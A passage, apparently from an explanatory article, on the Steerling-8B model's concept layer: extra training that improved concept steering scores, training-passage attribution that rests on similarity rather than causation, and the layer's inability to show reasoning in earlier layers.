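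They concluded that the model couldn't respond properly because its training had never included such additions, so they added four short phases of training that did. An average score combining fluency with how clearly the concept appeared rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before this extra training.

Steerling-8B also lists training passages related to its output, but it finds them by similarity, using an index that a different model produced. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that those passages caused the output.

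The concept layer can't show reasoning that happens before it. If Steerling-8B named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the contributions might show that a concept related to Texas had raised the score for "Austin". They wouldn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas or relied on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To find out, researchers would have to trace and alter activations in the earlier layers, as they did with Claude.
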